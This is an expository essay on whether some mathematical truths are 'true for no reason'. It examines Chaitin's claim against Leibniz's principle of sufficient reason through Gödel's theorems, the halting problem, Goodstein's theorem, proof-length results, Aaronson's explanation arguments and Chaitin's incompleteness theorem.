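# Whether some mathematical truths hold for no reason

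## What "true for no reason" could mean

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped found algorithmic information theory, holds that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His chief examples are the binary digits of Omega, the probability that a computer program eventually stops when coin tosses choose its bits. In *The Limits of Reason* (*Scientific American*, 2006), Chaitin offered these digits as a counterexample to the principle of sufficient reason, which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named and defended three centuries earlier.

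Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, as stated in the *Monadology* (Jonathan Bennett's 2004 translation), is roughly that no fact obtains, and no statement is correct, unless there is a sufficient reason why things are so and not otherwise. He adds that in most cases we cannot know the reason, which makes the principle hard to refute. A counterexample must be a truth for which no reason exists, and a mathematician who fails to find a reason has not shown that there is none.

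Leibniz also described what the reason for a mathematical truth looks like. A mathematician breaks a theorem down into simpler ideas and truths until only definitions, axioms and postulates remain, which nobody can prove or needs to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Leibniz thought that every necessary truth can be demonstrated this way in finitely many steps, while the analysis of a contingent truth, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, never ends. The entry also says that in some of Leibniz's texts, a sufficient reason is a proof that both demonstrates and explains. Logicians have since defined demonstration precisely, but have mostly left explanation to philosophers.

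### Formal systems and Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a computer can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system, has seven axioms about zero, the next-number operation, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic adds induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. The set theory ZFC is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

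A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods.

In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert assumed that Peano arithmetic was complete. If he had been right, every truth about whole numbers would have had a proof from one fixed list of axioms, much as Leibniz pictured it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that he was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. If F is a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, then there is a sentence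 R in the language of F such that F proves neither R nor its negation.

Gödel's own argument yields a slightly different sentence, G. He assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that "x is a proof of y" became a relation between numbers, which a formal system with enough arithmetic can check case by case. He then constructed G so that F proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so, by this equivalence, it would prove the negation of G. If F is consistent, it therefore does not prove G. Showing that F does not refute G either requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, namely that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that...". Rosser's change to the construction removed this extra assumption.

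G is also true if F is consistent. If G were false, some number would code a proof of G, and there is no such proof. Gödel's construction guarantees only that G is true if and only if it has no proof in F, although popular accounts often describe G as a sentence about its own unprovability.

Adding G to F as a new axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding the negation of G instead gives a system that is consistent, since F cannot prove G, but has a false axiom. The theorem does not apply to every theory. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete system of axioms, and so does elementary Euclidean geometry.

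Gödel's theorem concerns one formal system F at a time. The most common misreading is that it found truths nobody can prove. Any truth that F cannot prove has a trivial proof in another system, one that takes that truth as an axiom. The theorem does not settle whether this trivial proof amounts to a reason.

### The halting problem

A second route to incompleteness starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year may stop later or never.

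No program can solve the halting problem for all programs. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Alan Turing Solves the Halting Problem* gives the argument in a few lines of code. Suppose a procedure H takes any program and correctly returns "true" if the program halts and "false" if it does not. We can then write a program D that runs H on D itself. If H returns "true", D loops forever. If H returns "false", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

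The mathematics is not in dispute, but the usual textbook attribution of the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers needs a small correction. Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, calls the association an anachronism because the machines in Turing's paper print the endless digits of real numbers and so are supposed to run forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) examine the attribution at length in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

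Incompleteness follows from the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose that a formal system F is sound and complete, and that its language can express "p halts" for every program p. A computer could then decide whether any given p halts by generating the proofs in F one by one until it reached a proof of "p halts" or of "p never halts". Completeness ensures that it will find one of these proofs, and soundness ensures that the proved statement is true. But no program can do this, so no formal system that can express these statements is both sound and complete.

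If p halts, any system that contains Robinson arithmetic can prove it by recording the run step by step, so the unprovable truths about halting must concern programs that run forever. For every sound formal system of this strength, there is a program that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. This version of incompleteness is weaker than Rosser's, since it assumes soundness where he needs only consistency, and the argument so far does not identify the program. It is more useful for the question of reasons, because the unprovable truth is simply that a certain program never halts.

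### Five things a reason could be

When Chaitin's article appeared, Ben Crowell (2006) asked members of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics what they made of his claim that some mathematical truths hold for no reason, in a post titled *interpretation of Chaitin's work*. In the same thread, Aatu Koskensilta (2006) replied that it was unclear what "true for a reason" means for a mathematical statement, a complaint he credited to the logician Torkel Franzén. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen (2006), also replying in the thread, quoted two passages in which Chaitin explains the phrase differently. Adding Leibniz's usage and ordinary mathematical practice gives five possible meanings.

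On the simplest reading, a reason is a proof in a given system. In a passage Raatikainen quotes, Chaitin says that in pure mathematics the reason something is true "is called a proof". Peano arithmetic proves that there are infinitely many primes, so that truth has a reason in Peano arithmetic. The Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic has no reason there, though it has one in stronger systems. The system has to be named. Otherwise every truth would have a reason, because any truth can be proved by taking it as an axiom. Koskensilta tried to avoid naming a system by counting any proof from principles that mathematicians will come to accept. He was not convinced by his own suggestion, because he thought that people who call something true for no reason mean more than that nobody can explain it.

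In a stricter sense, a truth has a reason only if it has a short proof, one that people or their computers could handle. Crowell's question used the example of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. According to Chaitin, computers had verified it up to 10<sup>14</sup> by 2006. The statement "Goldbach holds up to 10<sup>14</sup>" therefore has a proof, a list of some fifty trillion sums. Unless someone proves the conjecture or finds an argument that covers many cases at once, the proof can't be much shorter, and for a large enough bound the list would be too long for any computer.

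In the sense Chaitin prefers, a truth has a reason if it follows from something simpler than itself. He traces this idea to Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). As he summarizes it in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, a theory must be simpler than the data it explains, or it explains nothing. He measures simplicity in bits, by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program computes the first million digits of pi, so they have a reason in this sense, but a million digits from a lottery machine almost certainly don't. In the *Monadology*, by contrast, "simpler" means closer to the basic ideas and has nothing to do with length. Chaitin's standard also leads to a more modest slogan than "true for no reason". In *On the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, he writes that the bits of Omega are "true for no reason simpler than themselves", which leaves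 room for a reason exactly as complicated as the fact.

A probability estimate also supports Goldbach's conjecture. Near 10<sup>14</sup>, about one whole number in 32 is prime. If primes were scattered at random with that density, an even number of this size would be the sum of two primes in tens of billions of ways, and larger even numbers in still more, so a counterexample beyond the verified range would be very unlikely. Unlike checking cases, the estimate bears on numbers that nobody has checked. Chaitin himself concedes that a search may stop just before it reaches a counterexample. The estimate is not a proof, however, and a hidden pattern in the primes could make it wrong.

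Finally, a reason can be an explanation of why the statement holds. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². A square of dots can be built from a single dot by adding L-shaped borders of 3 dots, then 5, then 7, each of which enlarges the square by one row and one column. This picture shows why the sums are squares, which a table of sums, however long, would not. Such an explanation is half of what Leibniz wanted from a sufficient reason.

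A theorem can be true for no reason in one of these senses but not in another, even when a schoolchild can follow it. The numbers 31, 331, 3331, 33331, 333331, 3333331 and 33333331 are all prime. Robinson arithmetic, a weak system, can prove this by dividing each number by every prime up to its square root and finding a remainder every time. The proof takes about twelve hundred divisions in all, which is short by a computer's standards.

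Whether the theorem follows from something simpler depends on which of Leibniz's texts one uses. Each division is a more elementary truth than the theorem, which would satisfy the standard in the *Monadology*. The case is weaker by Chaitin's count of bits, because Robinson's seven axioms take longer to write down than the theorem does. Raatikainen likewise observes that many simple and beautiful theorems can be proved only from axioms more complex than the theorems themselves.

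Seven unrelated numbers of these sizes would have roughly a one in 5.5 million chance of all being prime. Some facts about the list partly explain why these seven are. Every number ends in 1, which rules out the factors 2 and 5. Its digits add up to one more than a multiple of 3, which rules out 3. The remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 run through cycles that never reach zero. Allowing for these facts raises the chance to about one in eighty, which is still low. Ruling out a few more factors could raise it further, but the explanation never becomes a general law, because the next number in the sequence, 333333331, is 17 times 19607843.

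## Truths with no proof, or no short proof, in a given system

If a reason must be a proof in a given system, then the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true for no reason in that system. But mathematicians know that the sentence is true, so something other than a proof in that system must support it.

The argument that G, the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, is true assumes only that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent. More generally, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. With the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom, G follows in a few lines.

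G therefore has exactly as much support as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, likewise divides the case for such a sentence into a simple theorem that consistency implies G and the grounds for believing in consistency. The grounds are strong for Peano arithmetic, because the set theory ZFC constructs the set of whole numbers and proves that the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold there, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. The grounds are weaker for the Gödel sentence of ZFC itself, because a proof that ZFC is consistent needs assumptions beyond ZFC.

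### Goodstein's theorem

Gödel built the sentence G to be unprovable. Goodstein's theorem, by contrast, is about ordinary whole numbers. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, decades before anyone showed that it can't be proved in Peano arithmetic.

A Goodstein sequence can start from any whole number. Write the number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, then any exponents in those sums, and so on. For example, 19 is 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup> + 2 + 1. To get the next term, replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue, raising the base by one each time. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches 0.

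The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In base 2, the number 3 is 2 + 1, so replacing the 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3, this is the base itself, so the next term is 4 − 1 = 3. In base 4, the number 3 is a single digit with no 4 to replace, so from here the sequence falls by one at each step.

From 4 the sequence begins quite differently.

| Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
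|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2<sup>2</sup> | ω<sup>ω</sup> |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The values climb for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0. It has 3·2<sup>402653211</sup> − 2 terms, a number with more than 121 million digits.

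The reason lies in the last column of the table, which lists ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω<sup>ω</sup>. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond every tower ω, ω<sup>ω</sup>, ω<sup>ω<sup>ω</sup></sup> and so on. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, although an increasing one can go on forever. For instance, any step down from ω lands on a whole number, and from there only finitely many steps remain.

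*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) presents the proof in a few lines. It replaces the base with ω in every term, which gives each value an ordinal. When the base changes from 5 to 6, the ordinal stays the same, because ω stands for both. When we subtract 1, the ordinal falls, because smaller numbers in the same base have smaller ordinals. The ordinals in the last column therefore fall at every step, and since they can't fall forever, the sequence must reach 0. The values grow only because the base keeps growing, and the ordinals don't depend on the size of the base.

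Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed this in 1982, and Rathjen gives a proof using older tools. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic. He described a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. If every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is finite, the procedure can't go on forever, so no such proof exists and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Rathjen shows how to slow down any descending sequence that a simple program computes until some Goodstein sequence lasts at least as long. If Peano arithmetic could prove Goodstein's theorem, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

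According to Rathjen, Goodstein claimed in the first version of his paper that number theory could not prove his theorem. He removed the claim after the logician Paul Bernays pointed out that his statement, which concerned sequences whose base could grow at any rate, could not even be expressed in Gentzen's system.

*Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), a historical study, reports that logicians had generally forgotten Goodstein's paper until Kirby and Paris revived it, and that most people who cite the paper misstate its result.

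Peano arithmetic proves that the Goodstein sequence ends when it starts from 3 or any other particular number, because a proof can list every step. For 4 that list would be absurdly long, but it isn't needed, because Peano arithmetic can prove that every descent from ω<sup>ω</sup> is finite. It can prove the same for each fixed tower of ωs. It has no proof of the single sentence that says the sequence ends for all starting numbers.

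The ordinal proof relies on the claim that no sequence below ε₀ descends forever. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that this is the only principle in Gentzen's consistency proof that logicians do not almost universally accept as reasoning about finite objects. Someone who rejects it loses this reason for believing Goodstein's theorem. But someone can accept it without having heard of Goodstein sequences, so the reason does not presuppose the theorem. *The Ouroboros Goodstein Principle* (2026) discusses a close relative of Goodstein's process. This process's termination is unprovable even in KP, a much stronger system, but mathematicians have proved it, again by assigning ordinals.

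### Climbing to stronger systems

Any truth has a trivial proof in a system that takes it as an axiom, so the difficulty is knowing which axioms to add. Aaronson (2018) remarks in *Incompleteness ex machina* that no algorithm can make that choice infallibly.

In 1939 Alan Turing studied a more principled way to add axioms. Anyone who trusts a system should also trust that it is consistent, which the system itself can't prove. So we add the statement that it is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps we pool all the axioms and continue, numbering the stages with ordinals. Turing considered truths of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any one number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. Turing proved that for every such truth, some progression of this kind contains a proof by stage ω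 + 1, just after the first pooling.

Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 to every truth of arithmetic. At each stage he added a stronger principle, uniform reflection, which states that any formula the system proves for a particular number is true of that number. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give new proofs and work out how many stages are necessary. Truths that alternate more often between "for every number" and "there is a number" need more stages.

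The theorem does not show that extending trust in arithmetic far enough would give a reason for every arithmetical truth. A simplified version of Turing's trick shows why. Suppose a program prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, after each one, tests the next even number, starting from 4. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it prints 0 = 1 as a further axiom. Peano arithmetic plus the statement that the printed list is consistent then proves Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 on the list.

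If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program prints exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so the new statement only expresses the consistency of a system we already trust. But nobody could know that without knowing that the conjecture is true. In Turing's actual proof, the test is hidden in the description of the infinite stage, and Walsh points out that the consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof. Turing called his theorem "of no value" because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem along these lines would really assume that Fermat's theorem is true.

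Feferman's proof has the same limitation in a more intricate form. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that we can recognize his descriptions of the axioms as describing a natural system only if we already know the sentence in question. They add that the length of a progression measures the strength of a theory if we allow only natural descriptions of the ordinals, but Walsh stresses that nobody has a precise definition of "natural". So the result that some progression proves every truth does not give us a reason for every truth. The test is whether a person could come to accept the new axiom without first accepting the theorem, which is possible for Goodstein's theorem but not with the Goldbach trick.

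### Explanations that a computer can check

Perhaps a reason need not be a proof. The twin prime conjecture, that p + 2 is also prime for infinitely many primes p, is unproved, but the statistics of the primes support it so well that Aaronson considers it convincingly explained. He also shows that some mathematical truths have no explanation even in this looser sense if a computer can check the explanations and only true statements have them.

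Let E be a program that takes a statement and a proposed explanation, in any format, and accepts or rejects the explanation. Suppose E never accepts an explanation of a false statement. "E accepts x as an explanation of y" is a relation between numbers that a computer can check, just as "x is a proof of y" is, so Gödel's construction again yields a sentence S that is true if and only if E accepts no explanation of S. If S were false, E would accept an explanation of it, which contradicts the assumption. So S is true, and E accepts no explanation of it.

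Aaronson argues that E was a proof system all along. Gödel's argument uses only the system's soundness and a computer's ability to check its proofs, even though we usually think of a proof as deriving a theorem from axioms by rigid rules. Danylo Yakymenko, commenting on the post, notes that the argument through the halting problem also works with accepted explanations in place of proofs, and needs no self-reference.

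This result, which Aaronson calls "Explanation-Gödel", is easy to overstate, because S does have a good explanation. That explanation is the argument above, whose one premise is that E accepts only explanations of truths. Anyone with grounds to trust E has grounds to believe S, and could write a program that accepts this argument too, but the new program would miss a different sentence. So for each sound program there is a truth it can't explain, but the argument does not produce a single truth that every sound program misses. To get a truth with no explanation at all, one would need a single sound program that accepts everything anyone could rightly count as an explanation, and there is no evidence that such a program exists.

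### Plausibility arguments

Instead of a proof, we can ask only for a plausibility argument, which supports a statement but may turn out to be wrong, as many have. Aaronson credits the following construction to his former student Paul Christiano. Suppose a program P accepts or rejects plausibility arguments. We can construct a sentence T that is true if and only if P accepts no argument for T. If T is true, P accepts no plausibility argument for it. If T is false, P accepts an argument for a false statement.

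Accepting a falsehood was fatal for E but is not for P, since false statements often have decent arguments in their favour. Joshua Zelinsky gives an example in a comment on Aaronson's post. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, which is one of the easiest cases of Fermat's Last Theorem to prove, but a counting argument suggests otherwise. There are about N³ ways to choose x, y and z up to N, and x³ + y³ − z³ takes values up to roughly N³ in size. If those values were scattered at random, each doubling of N would bring a roughly constant number of new solutions, and so there would be infinitely many.

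T is true only if P accepts no plausibility argument for it. If P does accept one, running P on that argument disproves T. So a program that accepts some plausibility argument for every truth must also accept an argument whose acceptance disproves its conclusion. Aaronson concludes that this rules out some properties one might want P to have.

This does not rule out plausibility systems altogether. As Zelinsky notes, a program that accepts every argument for every statement covers all the truths, though it is useless. A useful program might cover the statements that interest mathematicians and miss only odd cases like T, or it might cover everything but give a few absurd verdicts. Another commenter objected that the plausibility of an argument depends on what else we know, so an argument can stop being plausible once we notice a contradiction. Aaronson agreed, and wrote that Christiano and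 his colleagues were working on these difficulties.

### Short theorems with long proofs

Some truths can be proved in a given system, but only by proofs too long to be of use. We can use Gödel's method again to construct a sentence L that is true if and only if Peano arithmetic has no proof of L with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. If L had such a short proof, checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would also give a proof that L is false, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, L has no proof that short and is therefore true. L does have a longer proof, which checks every string of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and shows that none of them proves L.

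Such a proof would be too long for anyone to write down. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, discuss a sentence of this kind and compare the length of its proof with the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, roughly 10<sup>80</sup>. Yet the previous paragraph outlines a short proof of L using one extra axiom, the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

Gödel announced a general result of this type in 1936. It concerns a series of systems, each stronger than the one before. Peano arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of such sets, and so on. According to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, the result is that for any system in the series and any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of that system has a proof of k steps in the next system up but no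 proof of f(k) or fewer steps in the system itself. Gödel never published a proof. Others proved versions of the claim, for example by counting symbols instead of steps, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the claim as Gödel made it.

Calude and Staiger show that in any consistent system with enough arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could decide whether any given statement is a theorem by checking every string up to that bound as a possible proof, but no computer can decide this for such systems. The argument fails for elementary Euclidean geometry, because a computer can decide its theorems.

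They also report a stranger result by Juris Hartmanis. He found infinite families of theorems, which he called "trivially true", that a simple program recognizes as theorems but whose shortest proofs in the system grow faster than any computable function of the theorems' length. For families of sentences about programs that never halt, the system cannot prove that the recognizing program is always right. If it could, running the program would give a proof of moderate length. The short reason for these theorems lies outside the system, as it does for L.

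### Proofs that check cases

Logicians constructed L and its relatives, like the Gödel sentence, for a purpose. The famous long proofs in ordinary mathematics are those in which a computer checks cases.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They compiled a list of arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in that map, and showed that each is "reducible", which means that a map containing it has a four-colouring if all smaller maps do. A smallest counterexample therefore can't exist. Their list had almost two thousand arrangements, and a team including Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour reduced it to 633 in the 1990s. People can follow the overall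 argument, but a computer has to check the arrangements.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7824 but not up to 7825. Their computer-generated proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and they published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes.

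The number 7825, where the colouring fails, is the largest member of seven Pythagorean triples, including (625, 7800, 7825) and (5180, 5865, 7825). In any successful colouring up to 7824, one of these triples must have its two smaller numbers both red and another must have them both blue, which leaves no colour for 7825. But this only restates the theorem in terms of the smaller numbers. The 200-terabyte proof establishes case by case that every such colouring contains two such triples.

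Aaronson mentions the four-colour theorem as a possible example of a theorem with a proof but no convincing explanation. A commenter called Woett objected that the theorem is easy to explain, because it follows immediately once someone understands what the list of arrangements is and what "reducible" means. The computer only confirms that a suitable list exists. Aaronson conceded that the proof explains the theorem "conditional on the couple thousand cases" coming out right, which seems a fair settlement. The Pythagorean triples proof is different. Appel and Haken had an idea about maps that would count as a reason even if the list had only ten arrangements. Heule and his colleagues had clever ideas about how to divide up the search, but their proof has no counterpart to reducibility.

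Neither proof shows that its theorem has no short proof. The length of a known proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and first proofs are often far longer than necessary. Calude and Staiger mention the theorem that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, which Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to prove and Niels Henrik Abel took nine. A proof that checks every case may also have a shorter alternative. To prove that a system has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, the natural method is to check every string of up to that length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Buss reports that Pavel Pudlák found proofs whose length grows only in proportion to n.

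### DeDeo's argument

In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) argues that truths without short proofs must be common, and that this makes mathematicians' confidence puzzling. He starts from Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture failed at some number a thousand digits long. One could prove the failure by subtracting each smaller prime from that number and showing that the remainder is not prime. But there are about 4 × 10<sup>996</sup> such primes, and DeDeo doubts that anyone would call such a list a good reason. He therefore proposes a weak no-coincidence principle, which replaces "a reason" with "a reasonably efficient proof", meaning one whose length grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the statement.

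He then turns to tautologies, formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" that are true whichever of their variables are true. If NP ≠ coNP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, then every proof system for tautologies whose proofs can be checked quickly leaves some of them without short proofs. The number of these hard tautologies grows exponentially with length. So either mathematicians keep coming across truths that have short proofs, which needs explaining, or a truth can hold for a good reason without having a short proof.

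DeDeo notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, implies many results in apparently unrelated fields, which may be a good reason to believe it but no guide to a proof. However, he points out that a lemma nobody can prove is of little use in proving other things, and mathematicians' success with the no-coincidence principle suggests that reasons and proofs usually go together. Alternatively, the principle may be false in general but work well as a habit. Mathematicians would give up on truths without short proofs and never find out that they were true.

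The weak point is the step from coincidences to truths in general. Gowers's principle applies only to what looks like an outrageous coincidence, and a tautology that is hard to prove may be just what we should expect from the odds. Take a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses, each of which picks three variables and forbids one of the eight combinations of their values. A given assignment of values satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)<sup>1000</sup>, about 10<sup>−58</sup>. There are only about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments, so the chance that any of them works is about one in 10<sup>28</sup>, and we should expect that none does. But in 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, as random formulas of this kind grow, almost all of them need exponentially long proofs that no assignment works in a basic proof system called resolution. The lack of short resolution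 proofs for such truths doesn't violate the no-coincidence principle, even in DeDeo's weak form.

To refute the weak principle, a truth would have to be both surprising and hard to prove. One candidate is the Pythagorean triples theorem, which states that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7825 with two colours gives some Pythagorean triple a single colour. There are about 9,500 triples among these numbers, and each has a 3/4 chance of getting both colours in a random colouring. If the triples were independent, more than 10<sup>1100</sup> colourings would give every triple both colours, but none do. The estimate is crude, because the triples share many numbers, and a better one might remove the surprise. Nor has anyone shown that the theorem lacks a short proof. DeDeo's definition can't settle this, because it concerns how proof length grows across a family of statements, and this is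 a single theorem.

DeDeo offers a possible counterexample. As far as anyone has counted, there are fewer primes than an estimate called the logarithmic integral predicts, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the two cross infinitely often. DeDeo suggests that the exact place of the first crossing is a great coincidence with no known reason. But any exact large value is improbable, just as every lottery draw is. He gives a better standard in a footnote, where he writes that if Goldbach's conjecture failed precisely at a number already famous in another branch of mathematics, we would feel that there had to be a good reason. In that case two unrelated descriptions would pick out the same number, whereas nothing else is known to pick out Littlewood's first crossing.

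DeDeo's point about hard tautologies still holds despite these objections, but only as a claim about truths in general. It also goes further than the results about L or the trivially true theorems, where one extra axiom made a long proof short. DeDeo cites work by Vikraman Arvind and colleagues according to which some hard tautologies remain whatever axioms we choose, unless we add for each tautology an axiom about as long as the tautology itself.

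## Incompressible strings and Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Chaitin prefers to test whether a truth has a reason by asking whether it follows from something simpler, and he measures simplicity in bits. The test is easiest to apply to strings of 0s and 1s, because a string, the program that outputs it and the axioms of a formal system can all be measured in bits. In the early 1970s this approach led him to a proof of incompleteness that yields infinitely many unprovable truths at once, all about such strings.

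### Program-size complexity

The program-size complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, gives the example of the pattern 000101 repeated a million times. That string has six million bits, but a program for it needs only the pattern, the number of repetitions and a loop. For a string without any pattern, the shortest program may be one that contains the whole string and prints it. Such a program exists for every string, so K(x) is never more than a constant above the length of x.

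K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose an interpreter, a program in language A that runs programs in language B, is 50,000 bits long. If we put it in front of the shortest B program for x, we get an A program for x that is 50,000 bits longer. So no string's complexity in A exceeds its complexity in B by more than 50,000 bits, however long the string is. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar limit in the other direction. A difference of 50,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it is 50 times the length of a 1,000-bit string. Chaitin (2002) concedes in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* that his theory assumes the choice of language is not too important, and that this assumption is debatable.

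Counting programs shows that most strings have no short program in a fixed language. Programs are strings of bits, with one of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are 2<sup>990</sup> − 1 programs shorter than 990 bits. Each outputs at most one string. Since there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 1,024 of them has a program shorter than 990 bits, and fewer than one in a million has one shorter than 980 bits.

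The same count works at every length. If we call a string of n bits incompressible when K(x) is at least n − 10, then more than 1,023 of every 1,024 strings of any given length are incompressible.

We can show that a string is compressible by giving one short program that outputs it. To show that a string is incompressible, we have to rule out every shorter program, and no algorithm can do this for every string because the halting problem is undecidable.

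### A limit on proofs of incompressibility

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem states that for every sound formal system F that contains Robinson arithmetic, there is a number L such that F can't prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, so the statement is true for all the others, but F can't prove it.

The proof uses a program that searches for proofs in F. Suppose 10,000 bits are enough for the axioms of F, a routine that goes through all possible proofs in order of length, and a checker that discards the invalid ones. The program also contains a number N. It stops at the first valid proof whose conclusion is "K(x) > N" for some string x, and prints x. Let N be 10,014, which takes 14 bits in binary. The whole program is then 10,014 bits long.

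If F proves "K(x) > 10,014" for some x, the program will find such a proof and print a string. That string has a program of 10,014 bits, so its complexity is at most 10,014. But F is sound, so the complexity must also be greater than 10,014. This is a contradiction, so F has no such proof, and the program searches forever. F can't prove any larger bound either, because "K(x) > 20,000" would immediately give "K(x) > 10,014". A longer list of axioms would only move the limit. If the fixed part took a million bits, a value of N slightly over a million would be enough, because N takes only about log<sub>2</sub> N bits to write down.

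The theorem requires only that F be consistent, and *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states it in that form. If the search stopped and printed x, F could record the run and prove that a 10,014-bit program outputs x. F would then have proved both "K(x) > 10,014" and its negation.

Chaitin compares the argument to a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) quotes a passage in which the paradox concerns "the first natural number which cannot be named in less than a billion words", a phrase that names the number in fourteen words. The paradox arises because the word "named" is vague. Chaitin replaces it with a property that a computer can check, that F has a proof that the string has no program of N bits or fewer. No such proof exists, and his phrase then describes nothing, so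 the result is a theorem instead of a paradox.

D'Abramo, in *On the information-theoretic approach to Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, objects that the proof is circular. He argues that a search routine can recognize only strings that its own few bits could describe, so it would never spot a proof about a string more complex than itself. But the routine doesn't need to know the string in advance. It needs only N to check whether the last line of a proof has the form "K(x) > N", and it then copies the string that appears in place of x. It would be absurd for a short program to produce a complex string this way, but the absurdity follows from assuming that F has such a proof, and the argument refutes that assumption.

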